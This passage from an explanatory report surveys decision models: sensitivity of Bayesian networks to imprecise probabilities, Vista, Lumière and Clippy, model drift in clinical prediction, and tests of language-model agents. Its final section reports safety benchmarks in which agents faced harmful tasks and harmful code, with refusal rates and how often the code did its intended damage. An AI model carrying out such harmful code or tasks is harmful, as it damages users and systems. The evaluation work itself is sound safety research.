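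They stop when the network works well enough, when further work would cost more than it is worth, or when nobody knows any more.

A probability's plausible range matters as much as its estimate. In one of their examples, a fictitious network predicts whether a cancer patient will fall into a coma. Moving one probability from 0 to 1 changes the prediction only from 0.31 to 0.34, while doing the same to another changes it from 0.22 to 0.34. However, the experts think the first could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.5, and they are fairly sure that the second lies between 0.75 and 0.85. Within these ranges the first has slightly more effect, so it deserves attention sooner.

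### How rough the numbers can be

Experts' estimates can be very rough. While building a network for detecting swine fever, a Dutch team asked 38 veterinary experts in six other countries for some of the probabilities that one Dutch expert had already supplied. In *Probability Assessments from Multiple Experts*, Van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues report that estimates of how often an infected pig with no other disease shows tear marks ranged from 0.15 to 0.95, while the Dutch expert had said 0.29. In one country a poor translation may have led people to answer the opposite question, but estimates also varied widely within other countries. The experts agreed much more about which of several situations made a sign more likely. For the server, agreement that one vendor's updates are riskier than another's wouldn't be enough, because the agent also needs to know whether either risk exceeds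 0.025.

Whether such errors matter depends on the model and its use. The best-known evidence that they can matter little comes from two papers by Pradhan, Henrion and colleagues, *The sensitivity of belief networks to imprecise probabilities* (1996) and the shorter *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?* The researchers added random errors to one kind of probability at a time in three Bayesian networks for diagnosing liver and bile diseases, with 42 to 245 nodes. They then ran simulated patients through the altered networks and measured the average probability assigned to the true diagnosis.

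The errors were large even at the lowest of the three levels, where one standard deviation multiplied or divided the odds by ten. That would change the server's fault probability from 0.05 to 0.34 or 0.005. The average probability of the true diagnosis still fell only modestly, though some kinds of error did more harm at the highest level. One reason is that the diagnosis is usually close to certain for a patient with many test results, so errors in a few probabilities barely affect it.

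Another reason is that they scored the networks using an average, in which errors that raise a probability in some cases and lower it in others can cancel out. Suppose one model correctly gives every update a fault probability of 0.05, while a second gives 0 to a random half of the updates and 0.10 to the rest. Both models average 0.05 and would get the same score. An agent using the first model always postpones, at an expected cost of $1,000 per update. An agent using the second installs half of the updates at a true expected cost of $2,000 each, which raises the average to $1,500.

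Henrion and colleagues expected decisions to be at least as robust as diagnoses, since a somewhat wrong probability often leads to the same action. That is true when the probability is far from the point where the best action changes. They also warned that predictions might be more sensitive to wrong probabilities than diagnoses, and that their networks relied heavily on noisy-OR tables. The server agent mostly predicts, because it has to judge what an update will do before installing it, and it has few observations to correct a bad starting estimate.

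Kipersztok and Wang (2001), in *Another look at sensitivity of Bayesian networks to imprecise probabilities*, argue that the method used in the 1996 experiments may give valid comparisons only when errors are small enough that the altered probabilities stay clustered around a single peak. All three error levels in those experiments were too large for that. This casts doubt on the finding that some kinds of probability matter more than others. It weakens the main result less, because smaller errors should do less harm.

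Onisko and Druzdzel repeated the experiment on Hepar II and again found that the average barely changed. They then counted correct diagnoses of real patients, using Hepar II and several smaller networks. Small errors still had little effect, but accuracy began to fall well before the errors became enormous. Overconfident probabilities, pushed towards 0 or 1, did less harm than random errors and much less than overcautious probabilities. This is reassuring for diagnosis, where exaggeration often leaves the same disease ranked first. Overconfidence could still do harm in the server decision, where an engineer who exaggerates the safety of an update by giving it a fault probability of 0.01 instead of 0.05 reverses the choice.

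Small errors can also reverse a conclusion when the evidence conflicts. In Henrion's apple tree diagram, the weather made it 95% certain that cold had damaged trees in the region, but nobody had reported any damage. The pathologist put the probability that damage would go unreported at only 0.025, so the diagram lowered the probability of damage to 0.33. If he had said 0.1, the result would have been 0.67. Van der Gaag, Kuijper and colleagues note in *Towards Uncertainty Analysis of Bayesian Networks* that researchers have since found very high sensitivity to individual probabilities in real networks, and that the networks in the 1996 experiments had a relatively simple structure.

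Rough estimates can be enough to beat an expert's rules. In *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis*, Kalagnanam and Henrion compared two ways of choosing which test to run next on a faulty motorcycle engine: following mechanics' rules of thumb, and calculating the best order from estimated failure probabilities and test times. The calculated order reduced the expected time to a diagnosis by 14% on average, and the result held when they varied the estimates.

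Mistakes in structure seem to be more dangerous than imprecise numbers. In *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Errors in Their Structure* (2024), Onisko and Druzdzel removed variables from medical networks and measured how well each network still recognised the most common diagnosis, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Most networks tolerated the loss of a few variables. But the score of a network for interpreting fetal heart recordings fell from 0.94 to 0.83 when they removed the most informative fifth of its variables, and to 0.64 when they removed the top two-fifths. They advise builders to concentrate on structure and worry less about precise numbers. The damage may be greater in practice, because they recalculated the remaining probabilities from patient data after each removal, and a builder who doesn't know that a variable is missing has no reason to do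 that.

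## Systems that acted on a built-in decision model

In the 1990s, a few programs used a decision model repeatedly without people meeting before each choice, but they mostly controlled minor things, such as which information appeared on a screen.

### Vista at mission control

The Vista project began in 1991 to help the engineers in Houston who monitored the two large engines that moved the Space Shuttle into orbit and slowed it for its return. If a reading looked wrong while an engine was firing, the engineers had to decide quickly what to do. Letting a failing engine run could destroy the Shuttle, but stopping it too soon could force the Shuttle to ditch in the ocean.

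Barry, Horvitz and colleagues, in *Vista Goes Online*, describe how the second version, Vista-II, worked:

1. The program reads live sensor data and converts each reading into a category such as low, normal or high.
2. A Bayesian network for each engine calculates the probability of every listed fault, including faults in the sensors themselves.
3. There are four possible actions: keep firing, stop, or switch to one of two backup configurations. For each action, the program multiplies the probability of each fault by a score for taking that action when that fault is present, and adds up the products.
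4. The program displays the results for the four actions and enlarges the panels that matter most at that moment.

The third step is the expected-utility rule. The model only advised flight controllers on what to do with the engine, but it did choose what to display. For example, when the probability of any fault passed a threshold, a detailed list of faults replaced the summary. Controllers could move the threshold with a slider or call up any display by hand.

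The scores came from a survey of all the flight controllers responsible for these engine firings, and reflected their "gut feeling" about the right response. Vista-II could therefore give a less experienced controller the group's usual judgement, even when some sensors had failed, but it couldn't correct a mistake that the whole group shared. The builders also added a setting that froze the results once a fault's probability was high enough, because some faults later start to resemble a different problem and the first diagnosis is usually right. The network apparently didn't represent how a fault's signs change over time, so the builders needed this separate rule.

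For the next version, Horvitz and Barry (1995), in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, developed a more exact way to choose what to show. They define the expected value of revealed information as

EVRI = EU(choice after seeing the extra item) − EU(choice without it)

where the computer calculates both expected utilities from all the data it has, including data that is not on the screen. Suppose the server's engineer is about to postpone an update, and the computer has a report that attackers are using the security hole, which raises the chance of a breach from 0.01 to 0.30. Postponing would now cost $30,000 on average and installing $2,000, so showing the report is worth $28,000. If the report raised the chance only to 0.015, postponing would cost $1,500 and would still be the better choice. Showing the report would then be worth nothing.

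This differs from the ordinary value of information because the computer already has the report. But a person needs time to read it, and the delay can be serious while an engine is firing, so Horvitz and Barry subtract any loss caused by the delay from the value of showing the report.

Vista-II went into service in 1993. Two years later, Horvitz and Barry expected NASA to certify a third version within a year. They wrote that experts and trainees had been "enthusiastic" but gave no figures on whether controllers made faster or better decisions. *Visualization Was Here* (2025), a study of Shuttle and Space Station flight controllers, found that they worked mainly with tables, simple line graphs, colour-coded status indicators and text logs. That finding does not suggest that Vista's approach spread through mission control, but the study examined how controllers use displays rather than how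 software selects them.

### Lumière

Eric Horvitz, who led the Vista research, also worked on Lumière, a Microsoft project that began in 1993 and aimed to work out what help a person needed with a program such as Excel, and when to offer it. Horvitz, Breese and colleagues (1998), in *The Lumière Project*, first studied whether people could judge this themselves.

The researchers gave volunteers spreadsheet tasks and told them that an experimental help system would sometimes offer advice. The advice actually came from Excel experts in another room, who could see the volunteer's screen but hadn't been told what the tasks were. The experts could often work out what a volunteer was trying to do, but they found it hard and were usually unsure. Bad advice caused problems because volunteers took it seriously and tried the features it mentioned, which made the experts think they had guessed correctly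 and send more of the same. With practice, the experts offered advice less readily, broke it into small steps and phrased it conditionally ("if you are trying to do x, then...").

The researchers used these observations to build a Bayesian network covering about 40 problems in Excel. They needed a special version of Excel because the ordinary one didn't report enough of what the user was doing. Software combined clicks and keystrokes into meaningful events, such as browsing menus or pausing after a burst of activity. Older events counted for less, and experts specified a half-life for some events, measured in further user actions.

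The network used these events to calculate the probability of each possible need and, separately, the probability that the user would want help now. If the second probability passed a threshold set by the user, a small window appeared with suggestions. In one demonstration, this happened after a user had searched several menus, selected the whole spreadsheet and paused. If the user ignored the window, it showed a brief apology and closed, and the program didn't offer help again until the most likely topics had changed.

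The threshold stands in for a comparison of costs. If wanted help saves the user *b* seconds and unwanted help wastes *c* seconds, offering help is worthwhile on average when its probability *p* of being wanted satisfies

*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, or *p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

Suppose good advice saves 40 seconds. If an unwanted window wastes 10 seconds, the program should offer help whenever *p* is above 0.2. But if bad advice misleads people and wastes two minutes, as it could with the volunteers, the threshold rises to 0.75. Users moved a slider towards "bother me less" or "bother me more" instead of estimating these values themselves. The team also experimented with calculating the threshold from a user's stated preferences about interruptions.

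### The Office Assistant

In January 1997 Microsoft released Office 97 with the Office Assistant. Its default character, an animated paper clip, became known as Clippy. The Assistant came from the Lumière research but differed from the prototype in almost every way that Horvitz and his colleagues considered important.

| | Lumière prototype for Excel | Office Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Range | about 40 problems | up to thousands of goals in each program |
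| Evidence from actions | combinations of events over time | a few simple, recent actions |
| User's skill | remembered between sessions | ignored |
| Typed questions | combined with recent actions | analysed separately |
| Help nobody asked for | offered above the user's threshold | tips triggered by simple rules |

The first four rows come from the 1998 paper, which adds that the Assistant gave the results of its Bayesian reasoning only when a user asked for help. Horvitz explains the last row on his web page about the research, *Lumiere Project*. The Office team added "a relatively simple rule-based system" on top to bring up the character with tips. When Horvitz's team heard this plan, it worried that users would find the tips distracting.

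The best-known tip from Microsoft's Office Assistant appeared when somebody typed "Dear", a name and a return, and said that the user seemed to be writing a letter. Salon (1997) wrote that "unsolicited bad advice is much more annoying than no advice at all", as the experiment with the hidden experts also suggested. Fortune (2016) calls the character "almost universally reviled" and reports that Microsoft switched it off by default in 2001.

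Steven Sinofsky, who helped lead the development of Office 97, disagrees with Horvitz about the cause. In *042. Clippy*, a chapter of his memoir, he calls the letter tip "really the mistake". He also writes that the artificial intelligence "proved inadequate at the time" because Office had too many commands and too many decisions to make at any moment. He resented Horvitz's later complaint that Office had used too little of the research.

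Horvitz's account of what shipped is more convincing, because Sinofsky's earlier Microsoft blog post, *More about learning from the past*, also describes the statistical part as responding to the user. For example, people who opened the print window, cancelled and opened it again could click on the character to get help with printing. Clippy's reputation is therefore poor evidence against decision models, because no model weighed the benefit of its interruptions against the disruption they caused.

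But it isn't evidence for them either. Horvitz and colleagues did not report how often people wanted the help their prototype offered, and a network for 40 problems might well have given worse advice if expanded to cover thousands. Sinofsky could be right that the full method would also have failed in 1997.

Microsoft shipped the part of Lumière that estimated what users needed but left out the part that decided whether to act. Office 95 had already included Lumière's method for interpreting typed questions, and the Assistant again used a Bayesian approach.

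### Bayesian networks in healthcare

Doctors have had far more of these models to choose from. For *A Comprehensive Scoping Review of Bayesian Networks in Healthcare* (2020), Kyrimi, McLachlan and colleagues screened 3,810 papers and selected 123 from 2012 to 2018, each of which two reviewers read closely. They found no evidence that any of the models was in clinical use. Three papers included a small study of whether the model could affect doctors' decisions, and none reported a trial of its actual effect.

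The reviewers also looked for other properties a useful model should have. Most papers described a benefit to patients or doctors and tested the model's accuracy. Only 34% of the models seemed credible, meaning they had clear logic and appeared to describe what they were meant to. Only 5% of the papers showed that a model worked on data from elsewhere or from another period. The review puts the share that proposed a user interface at under 1%, but it names six such papers, which would be about 5%.

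The review's count of zero out of 123 could easily have missed models in use. Researchers usually publish a paper when they have just built a model, before a hospital has had time to adopt it. Kyrimi and colleagues acknowledge that evidence of later use might be in company reports or the press. They therefore judged adoption partly by whether a model had the properties they thought necessary for usefulness. The review would have counted a model with a poorly written paper as unused even if a hospital was using it.

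Many of the models were also not meant for bedside use. The follow-up review, *Bayesian networks in healthcare* (Kyrimi, Dube and colleagues, 2021), covers 116 of the papers, 37 of which used data to learn about associations or causes. Most of the others estimated probabilities, usually for a diagnosis, and left the choice of treatment to the doctor. The low rate of adoption is therefore better evidence about medical Bayesian networks than about full decision models.

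The 2021 review groups the barriers to adoption under six headings:

- poor or missing data
- clinicians' resistance to new technology
- models that clinicians don't find credible
- no demonstrated effect on care
- poor predictive accuracy
- no evidence that the model works elsewhere

These barriers are the opinions of people who build models. Kyrimi and colleagues collected them from the papers, most of which hardly discussed barriers, and did not ask doctors why they weren't using the models. They conclude that researchers' failure to connect barriers with solutions is "very likely the reason" for the gap between research and use, but this is a guess. Researchers may also have had no money for a trial, or have wanted only a publication.

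### Other influence diagrams in the field

The survey *Real-World Applications of Influence Diagrams* cites models for treating mildew in winter wheat, managing jaundice in newborn babies, running a telemarketing operation in real time and controlling a drill. In this literature, however, an "application" can be a model that researchers built for a real problem but nobody used regularly. The survey also cites Lumière, although the part of Lumière that decided when to offer help never shipped. Of the systems described here, Vista-II has the best-documented claim to using probabilities and utilities together in daily work, and that claim comes from its builders.

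### Why some systems came into use

Four features may explain why people used some systems and not others: the decision was narrow and recurring, data arrived automatically, someone in the organisation was responsible for the system, and users could overrule it with little effort. No study has tested these explanations, and the histories support some more than others.

The case for limiting these systems to narrow decisions is fairly good. Vista-II chose among four actions, and NASA had a list of the possible faults in advance. Sinofsky blames the number of commands for the Assistant's difficulties. However, the Assistant's help on request covered thousands of goals and still shipped. A wrong suggestion does less harm when the user has asked for help and can pick another suggestion from a list, so narrowness probably matters most when software acts without being asked.

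Automatic data made Vista-II practical, since operators have no time to type in sensor readings while an engine is firing. By contrast, medical researchers often complain about their data, and Pathfinder's users had to describe each slide by hand. But the Lumière prototype also received its data automatically, and Microsoft didn't ship the prototype's method for deciding when to interrupt. Automatic data may be necessary for a system that acts on a built-in decision model, but it isn't enough.

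The importance of an owner is mostly an inference. Matthew Barry, who helped build Vista, worked in the NASA section that was going to use it, but Lumière's researchers had to persuade a separate product division, which made its own decision about interruptions. Kyrimi and colleagues give the related advice of involving clinicians in building and reviewing models, but they have no comparison showing that hospitals then use the models.

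An easy override is a limited safeguard because it works only if people recognise that the system is wrong. Vista-II had sliders and buttons for overruling it, and Lumière's window disappeared if the user ignored it. Users could switch off the Office Assistant, yet they still hated it. The volunteers in Microsoft's study were free to ignore the hidden experts, but they followed bad advice anyway.

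People may also stop using a system because it rarely changes their decisions. Kyrimi and colleagues write that this is true of doctors, however accurate the system is. They offer this as general advice and did not test it, but it follows the same reasoning as the value of information. It also raises a problem for Vista-II, whose scores came from the controllers themselves. Experienced controllers would usually have agreed with the system, so it would have been useful mostly to novices, or when sensors failed or there was too much to read.

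### The limits of deployment histories

An organisation's use of a system is a poor measure of how good the system's decisions are. Millions of people had the Office Assistant because they bought Office to write documents. NASA could have kept Vista-II for its clearer screens even if nobody followed its recommendations. Serious engine faults were rare, so several years of service might have included very few cases where Vista-II's recommendations mattered.

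As with decision analysis in companies, good systems can disappear for reasons unrelated to their quality, or stay secret. For example, Kyrimi and colleagues mention signs that the health company Babylon was using Bayesian networks in unpublished work, but their only evidence was limited marketing material.

Neither the Vista papers nor the Lumière paper compares results with the model to results from similar cases handled without it. The models' choices were also easy to reverse or ignore, since a controller could reopen a panel and a spreadsheet user could ignore a window. An agent that installs a faulty update at 3 a.m., however, could take customers' payments offline before anyone can overrule it.

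## What happens to models after they are built

Analysts have paid little attention to maintenance because most of their models were used only briefly. Phillips's clients could throw a model away once they knew what to do, and Matheson (2015), in *The Golden Anniversary of Decision Analysis*, recalls that consulting suited "complex one-of-a-kind decisions". Some clients reused software from earlier projects, but he doesn't describe how they kept it up to date. When companies closed their internal decision analysis groups, they probably lost the people best able to revise old models.

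A model that guides an agent has no such end. The payment server gets a new security update every week, and the agent applies the same decision tree each time until somebody changes it.

### Four ways a model goes out of date

A model can go out of date because its probabilities change, because causes start to work differently, because new options appear or because the owner's values change. Each of these could happen to the original server tree:

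| What changes | Example | Cost of installing | Cost of postponing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | the original tree | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| A probability | a published exploit makes breaches more likely | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| The causal structure | postponing makes the next installation riskier | $2,000 | $3,000 |
| The options | the server gains automatic rollback | $250 | $1,000 |
| The owner's values | the owner minds a breach more | $2,000 | $2,500 |

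In the last four rows the agent should install the update, but the old model still recommends postponing.

Suppose someone publishes code that exploits a security hole in any server of this type that is a week behind on its updates. The probability of a breach rises from 0.01 to 0.04, so postponing an update has an expected cost of 0.04 × $100,000 = $4,000. That is $2,000 more than updating immediately, so fifty wrong postponements lose an average of $100,000 in total. The two options tie at a breach probability of 0.02, so a rough new estimate of that probability is enough to choose between them.

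In the structural example, every number in the old tree is still right, but the vendor has started to build each update on the previous one. Skipping a week now raises the chance that the next installation fails from 0.05 to 0.10, which adds 0.05 × $40,000 = $2,000 to the cost of postponing. Somebody has to add a branch for this effect, because better estimates of the existing numbers won't capture it.

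The owner's values can change without leaving any trace on the server, so the agent's designers will learn of a change only if they ask. For example, an owner who watches a competitor lose its customers after a breach may decide that avoiding a breach is worth $250,000 instead of $100,000.

Values can also go out of date even when the owner's preferences stay the same. Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani (1989), in *Update on the Pathfinder Project*, explain why their program treated some wrong diagnoses as much worse than others. A patient with Hodgkin's disease had a 90% chance of a cure with immediate treatment. If a doctor mistook the disease for a viral infection, that chance could fall below 20% by the time the patient came back. A better treatment for advanced disease would make the mistake less harmful, so the expert would have to reassess the utility assigned to it even if he felt the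 same about dying.

### XCON

A large system can need a lot of upkeep. From the early 1980s, the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation used a program called XCON to configure the computer systems it sold. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University had developed XCON with the company. After seven years it had 6,200 rules, and about half of them changed every year, or about 60 a week.

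XCON still worked well enough, but Digital found it harder and harder to change. The company designed a new rule language, RIME, to make maintenance easier, and began writing XCON's successor in it.

XCON consisted of rules, with no probabilities or utilities, so its rate of change can't be used to estimate how quickly decision models change. Much of the work came from changes to Digital's own catalogue. The company estimated that 40 to 50% of the product knowledge in the system changed each year. A decision model covering the same products would have needed new entries too. It could have saved some work where many recommendations depended on the same cost, because someone would have had to update that cost only once. But adding a new cause to a decision model takes a lot of work, since each one multiplies the number of probabilities in a table.

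Repairs can also introduce errors, as Pathfinder's builders found when they revised a probability of zero. The builders had to maintain the software as well as the medical knowledge. In a little over five years, they moved the program from a mainframe to a workstation and then to a Macintosh, and changed its programming language twice.

### Drift in clinical prediction models

The best measurements of how models age come from hospitals. A clinical prediction model estimates a patient's risk of some event, such as kidney injury. It is well calibrated if, for example, about 10 of every 100 patients given a 10% risk have the event. Discrimination is its ability to give higher risks to patients who will have the event than to those who won't. An agent that compares expected costs needs good calibration, because doubling every probability could reverse its decision without changing how the patients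 are ranked.

Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, built seven models from patients admitted to US veterans' hospitals in 2003 and tested them on the next nine years of admissions. All seven maintained their discrimination but came to overestimate the risk. The error grew over time in the regression models and stayed small in the machine learning models. One reason for the overestimates was that kidney injury became less common. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* reports a fall from 7.7% to 6.2% of admissions.

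The same article describes a larger error in EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery. Researchers checked it against 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died and EuroSCORE predicted 5.6%. By the end, 2.8% died but the average prediction had risen to 7.6%, or 2.7 times the true rate. If the server's fault probability of 0.05 in the tree were too high by the same factor, the true probability would be about 0.018, which is low enough to make installing the better choice.

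As well as changes in the patients and their treatment, changes in how staff measure a model's inputs can disrupt its calibration. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* cites nine real examples of measurement changes that did so. Using a model can also make it less accurate, when doctors act on its predictions and so change the outcomes it was built to predict. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* warns of this for T-MACS, an algorithm for patients with suspected heart problems.

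In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in daily use at a large healthcare organisation, which had left them unchanged for 18 to 24 months. He measured calibration partly by its slope, which is 1 for a well-calibrated model and lower when the predictions are too extreme. For a system that predicted which patients would soon need intensive care, the slope was 1.01 before deployment, 0.88 in the first six months and 0.71 afterwards. Its discrimination, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell only from 0.82 to 0.81 and then 0.78, so a hospital that tracked discrimination alone would have noticed the problem late.

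Kopanitsa concludes that calibration often fails first, but his radiology system fits that pattern poorly because its discrimination dropped from 0.86 to 0.83 within six months and then to 0.79. Across the four systems, worsening calibration was linked mainly to more inputs going missing or arriving late, and only weakly to changes in patient demographics. These are correlations from one organisation, and Kopanitsa does not identify the systems.

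### Whether drift changes the choice

A model can lose calibration without giving worse advice, because a slightly wrong probability often leads to the same choice.

Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, looked for this in models of sepsis, delirium and kidney injury at two German hospitals. They used a measure called net benefit, which counts correct alerts and subtracts false ones according to how much harm they do:

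Net benefit = TP/*N* − (FP/*N*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Here TP is the number of correct alerts, FP is the number of false alerts, *N* is the number of predictions and *t* is the risk at which a doctor would act. A doctor who acts at a risk of 0.2 treats the harm of four false alerts as equal to the benefit of one correct alert.

Calibration shifted for the sepsis and delirium models, but net benefit did not differ significantly between years for any of the models. This is good evidence that drift need not make a model less useful. But sepsis and delirium each affected only about 1 to 2% of patients, so the test could have missed a small loss. Most of the researchers worked for Dedalus, a health software company, and were testing their own models.

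Prediction models have no options or values that can go out of date, so even this study covers only some of the ways a decision model can. Health economists build decision models to judge whether a treatment is worth its price, and these can go out of date in all four ways. A drug gets cheaper when its patent expires, a rival drug adds an option, trials of a new combination change what is known about causes and effects, and a health service may revise what it will pay for an extra year of life. The most useful test would be to rerun a set of ten-year-old models with current inputs and count how many recommendations change. This kind of evidence is missing for decision models in general, so nobody can yet estimate how long one stays reliable.

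### Agents with outdated memories

A language-model agent might seem able to do its own maintenance, since it can read about the exploit in the news. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, tested a similar ability. They wrote 400 scenarios in which a user tells an assistant something and later mentions a fact that makes it out of date without saying so. For example, a user who cycles to work every day later asks how to recover from a broken leg. The researchers hid both remarks in a long history of other conversations and tested each assistant in three ways:

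- They asked directly whether the old information was still true.
- They made a request that took the old information for granted, such as a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day.
- They made an ordinary request, such as a commuting plan for the week, to find out whether the assistant would take the change into account.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the ordinary language models, got 55.2% right overall. When the new remark concerned the same fact as the old one, such as the city where the user lived, the model passed 92% of the direct questions and 71% of the ordinary requests, but only 30% of the requests with an outdated assumption. When the change was indirect, as with the broken leg, the scores fell to 69%, 55% and 14%.

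News of an exploit is an indirect change of this kind, because the report won't mention the 0.01 in the server's tree. An agent might correctly answer that the old figure is too low and still postpone the next update. A decision model that picks the action helps with this failure to act, because once somebody enters the new probability, a solver uses it in every later decision. It is still difficult to notice that the probability needs changing.

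Chao and colleagues also examined LightMem, a system that stores memories for a language model. When new evidence arrived, LightMem found the matching old memory 60.5% of the time but marked only 3.3% of those memories as needing an update. The researchers built an alternative, CUPMem, which identifies the older memories that new information affects as soon as that information arrives. With CUPMem, the score of a small model, GPT-4o-mini, rose from 8.7% to 68%, but it still passed only 32% of the ordinary requests after direct changes and 43% after indirect ones.

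The scenarios were synthetic conversations about everyday life. The AI models tested date from early 2026 or before, so current agents may do much better. None of the assistants had a decision model to maintain, but CUPMem's method would suit one. A designer could record next to each probability which facts it depends on, so that news about any of those facts prompts a review.

### When to review a model

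The simplest trigger for a review is a fixed date. The developers of QRISK, a British model of heart disease and stroke risk, update it every year and have added new predictors, so a scheduled review can fix a model's structure as well as its numbers. But a model can become outdated between reviews. If the exploit appears the day after an annual review, an agent that handles one update a week will make about fifty wrong decisions before the next review and lose the full $100,000.

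More frequent reviews shorten that wait. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that frequent recalibration, which adjusts a model's predictions without rebuilding it, worked better than the other methods tested. But *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* found in simulations that updating a model when nothing had changed made its calibration slightly worse. When the true rate of events was changing, a model without updates got steadily worse.

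Part of the difficulty in updating a model is choosing how much recent data to use. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, a study of COVID-19 patients, explains that using data from a short period lets the model adapt quickly to changes but may provide too few cases, while a longer period provides enough cases but makes the model slower to adapt. The researchers chose to use the latest 2,000 patients.

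Another approach is to monitor prediction errors and update the model when they grow. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, tested this on 1.7 million operations at US veterans' hospitals. They trained three models on 2013 data to predict deaths, readmissions and pneumonia after surgery. For the next ten years, a program monitored each model's calibration and recalibrated the model when errors increased, which happened twice for deaths, six times for readmissions and four times for pneumonia. Eight of these twelve updates came in 2014, just after training, or in 2020, when the pandemic began. Yearly updates would have been unnecessary in many years and could have come months late in 2020.

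The updates kept the death and pneumonia models calibrated but did not restore their accuracy in separating high-risk from low-risk patients. Monitoring the average also hid problems in smaller groups. The pneumonia model's accuracy fell more for Black patients than for White patients, and the updates improved it for both groups without closing the gap. An owner who monitors only the average across a hundred servers could similarly miss a growing error on the five that handle payments.

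Monitoring a model's errors works badly for rare events. If the server's breach probability rises to 0.04, there is still a 13% chance of no breach in the next fifty postponements (0.96⁵⁰ = 0.13). Suppose the owner reviews the model after a second breach. The chance of a review within fifty postponements would be only 60%, and it would be 9% even if the breach probability were still 0.01. By the time of that review, the two breaches would have cost $200,000. If the model switches to installing every update, the owner gets no more evidence about postponing, and so can't learn from results when postponing has become the better choice again.

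Monitoring inputs can give an earlier warning than monitoring outcomes. Kopanitsa found that missing and late data showed up before calibration declined or at the same time, whereas some outcomes took weeks to reach the records. The number of alerts can also be a warning. Early in the pandemic, alerts from one sepsis model rose by 43%, and the model was temporarily switched off. The staff who received those alerts could see that something had changed, but an agent that wrongly postpones updates may produce nothing unusual.

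A designer could also have the agent stop and ask for help when a case falls outside the model's scope, such as an update from a vendor that isn't in its tables. This resembles what a radiologist does when no standard description fits a patient, but none of these studies tested it as a trigger for review. This check would miss most of the changes in the server example, because an ordinary update from a familiar vendor looks the same after somebody publishes an exploit, after automatic rollback becomes available and after the owner changes his mind about breaches.

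A more direct method, which also needs testing, uses sensitivity analysis. With everything else unchanged, the original recommendation to postpone is wrong if the probability of a breach rises above 0.02, the probability of a fault falls below 0.025, a breach costs more than $200,000 or an outage costs less than $20,000. The owner could list these four limits and check them against security news, the vendor's record and the company's own priorities. The owner would then review the decision on the day the exploit was published, before any breach. But the list covers only quantities already in the tree, so somebody still has to check periodically for new options and for effects of postponing that the tree leaves out.

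## Tests of language-model agents that use decision models

Unlike a company, an AI agent can repeat the same task with and without a decision model. The tests so far differ mainly in how much of the decision the language model makes.

### A program that picks the action

One of the earlier tests left the final choice to ordinary code. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DeLLMa*, had a language model supply the parts of a decision model in four steps:

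1. The language model lists uncertain factors that could affect the user's goal, with a few possible values for each.
2. It rates each value on a six-step scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely". A program converts the ratings to probabilities and treats the factors as independent.
3. The program draws random futures from these probabilities and pairs them with the options. The language model ranks the pairs in batches, and a statistical method turns the rankings into utilities.
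4. The program averages the utilities for each option and picks the highest.

In the farming task, the language model read a US government report from September 2021 and chose which fruit to plant. The right answer was the fruit whose price times yield was highest the following year. In the stock task, the model chose which stock to buy on 1 December 2023 and sell at the end of the month. Each task had 120 problems with different sets of options.

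For comparison, the researchers asked GPT-4 directly, took a majority vote over several of its answers, and tried a prompt that asked for the unknown factors, then their likelihood, then a decision. When there were many fruits to choose from, all three methods often did worse than random guessing, partly because GPT-4 tended to repeat the mood of the report. DeLLMa's best results were 73.3% correct on farming and 64.2% on stocks. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, got 33.3% and 35.0% when asked directly, at a similar cost per problem.

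The gap is large, but it rests on less evidence than 120 independent problems would provide. The farming problems are all the possible combinations of seven fruits, judged on a single year's results. Knowing only which fruit would do best is enough to get at least 63 of them right, and knowing the best two is enough to get at least 94 (78%), so one lucky opinion about one fruit could change the score a great deal. The stock problems use only seven shares over a single month.

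The probabilities also mattered surprisingly little for GPT-4. When Liu and colleagues gave every value of a factor the same probability, its score in a smaller version of the farming test fell only from 60.0% to 58.3%, or two problems out of 120. Claude 3's score fell more, from 40.8% to 32.5%. Most of GPT-4's gain seems to have come from comparing many concrete futures, whether or not they were likely. Equal probabilities would lead to the wrong choice for the payment server. If a fault and a breach each had a probability of 0.5, installing the update would cost $20,000 on average and postponing it $50,000, so the agent would install it.

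### An influence diagram in the prompt

Causal Influence Prompting puts a text version of an influence diagram before the agent's prompt and leaves the choice of action to the language model. The model builds the diagram by calling functions that add nodes or arrows, and labels each value node as helpfulness or safety. Before each action, it must write down which node it has reached, what would help the user and what could cause harm. After the action, a second prompt gives it the diagram, that action and its new observation. The model describes any risks, then adds or changes nodes, or leaves the diagram unchanged if nothing important is new.

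Hahm and colleagues tested this on three benchmarks. In MobileSafetyBench, an agent operates a simulated Android phone, with 35 harmless tasks and 35 risky ones. RedCode-Exec has 4,050 cases involving harmful code. AgentHarm has 176 harmful tasks and 176 harmless ones that resemble them. The main comparison was with existing safety prompts, which tell the agent to look for risks before it acts. These are the refusal rates on harmful or risky tasks for agents based on GPT-4o:

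| Benchmark | Safety prompt | Influence diagram |
|---|---|---|
| MobileSafetyBench | about 26% | 80% |
| RedCode-Exec | 31% | 47% |
| AgentHarm | about 74% | 87% |

On RedCode-Exec, the share of cases in which the code did its intended damage also fell, from 54% to 42%. Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the open model Qwen2.5-72B improved on that benchmark too.

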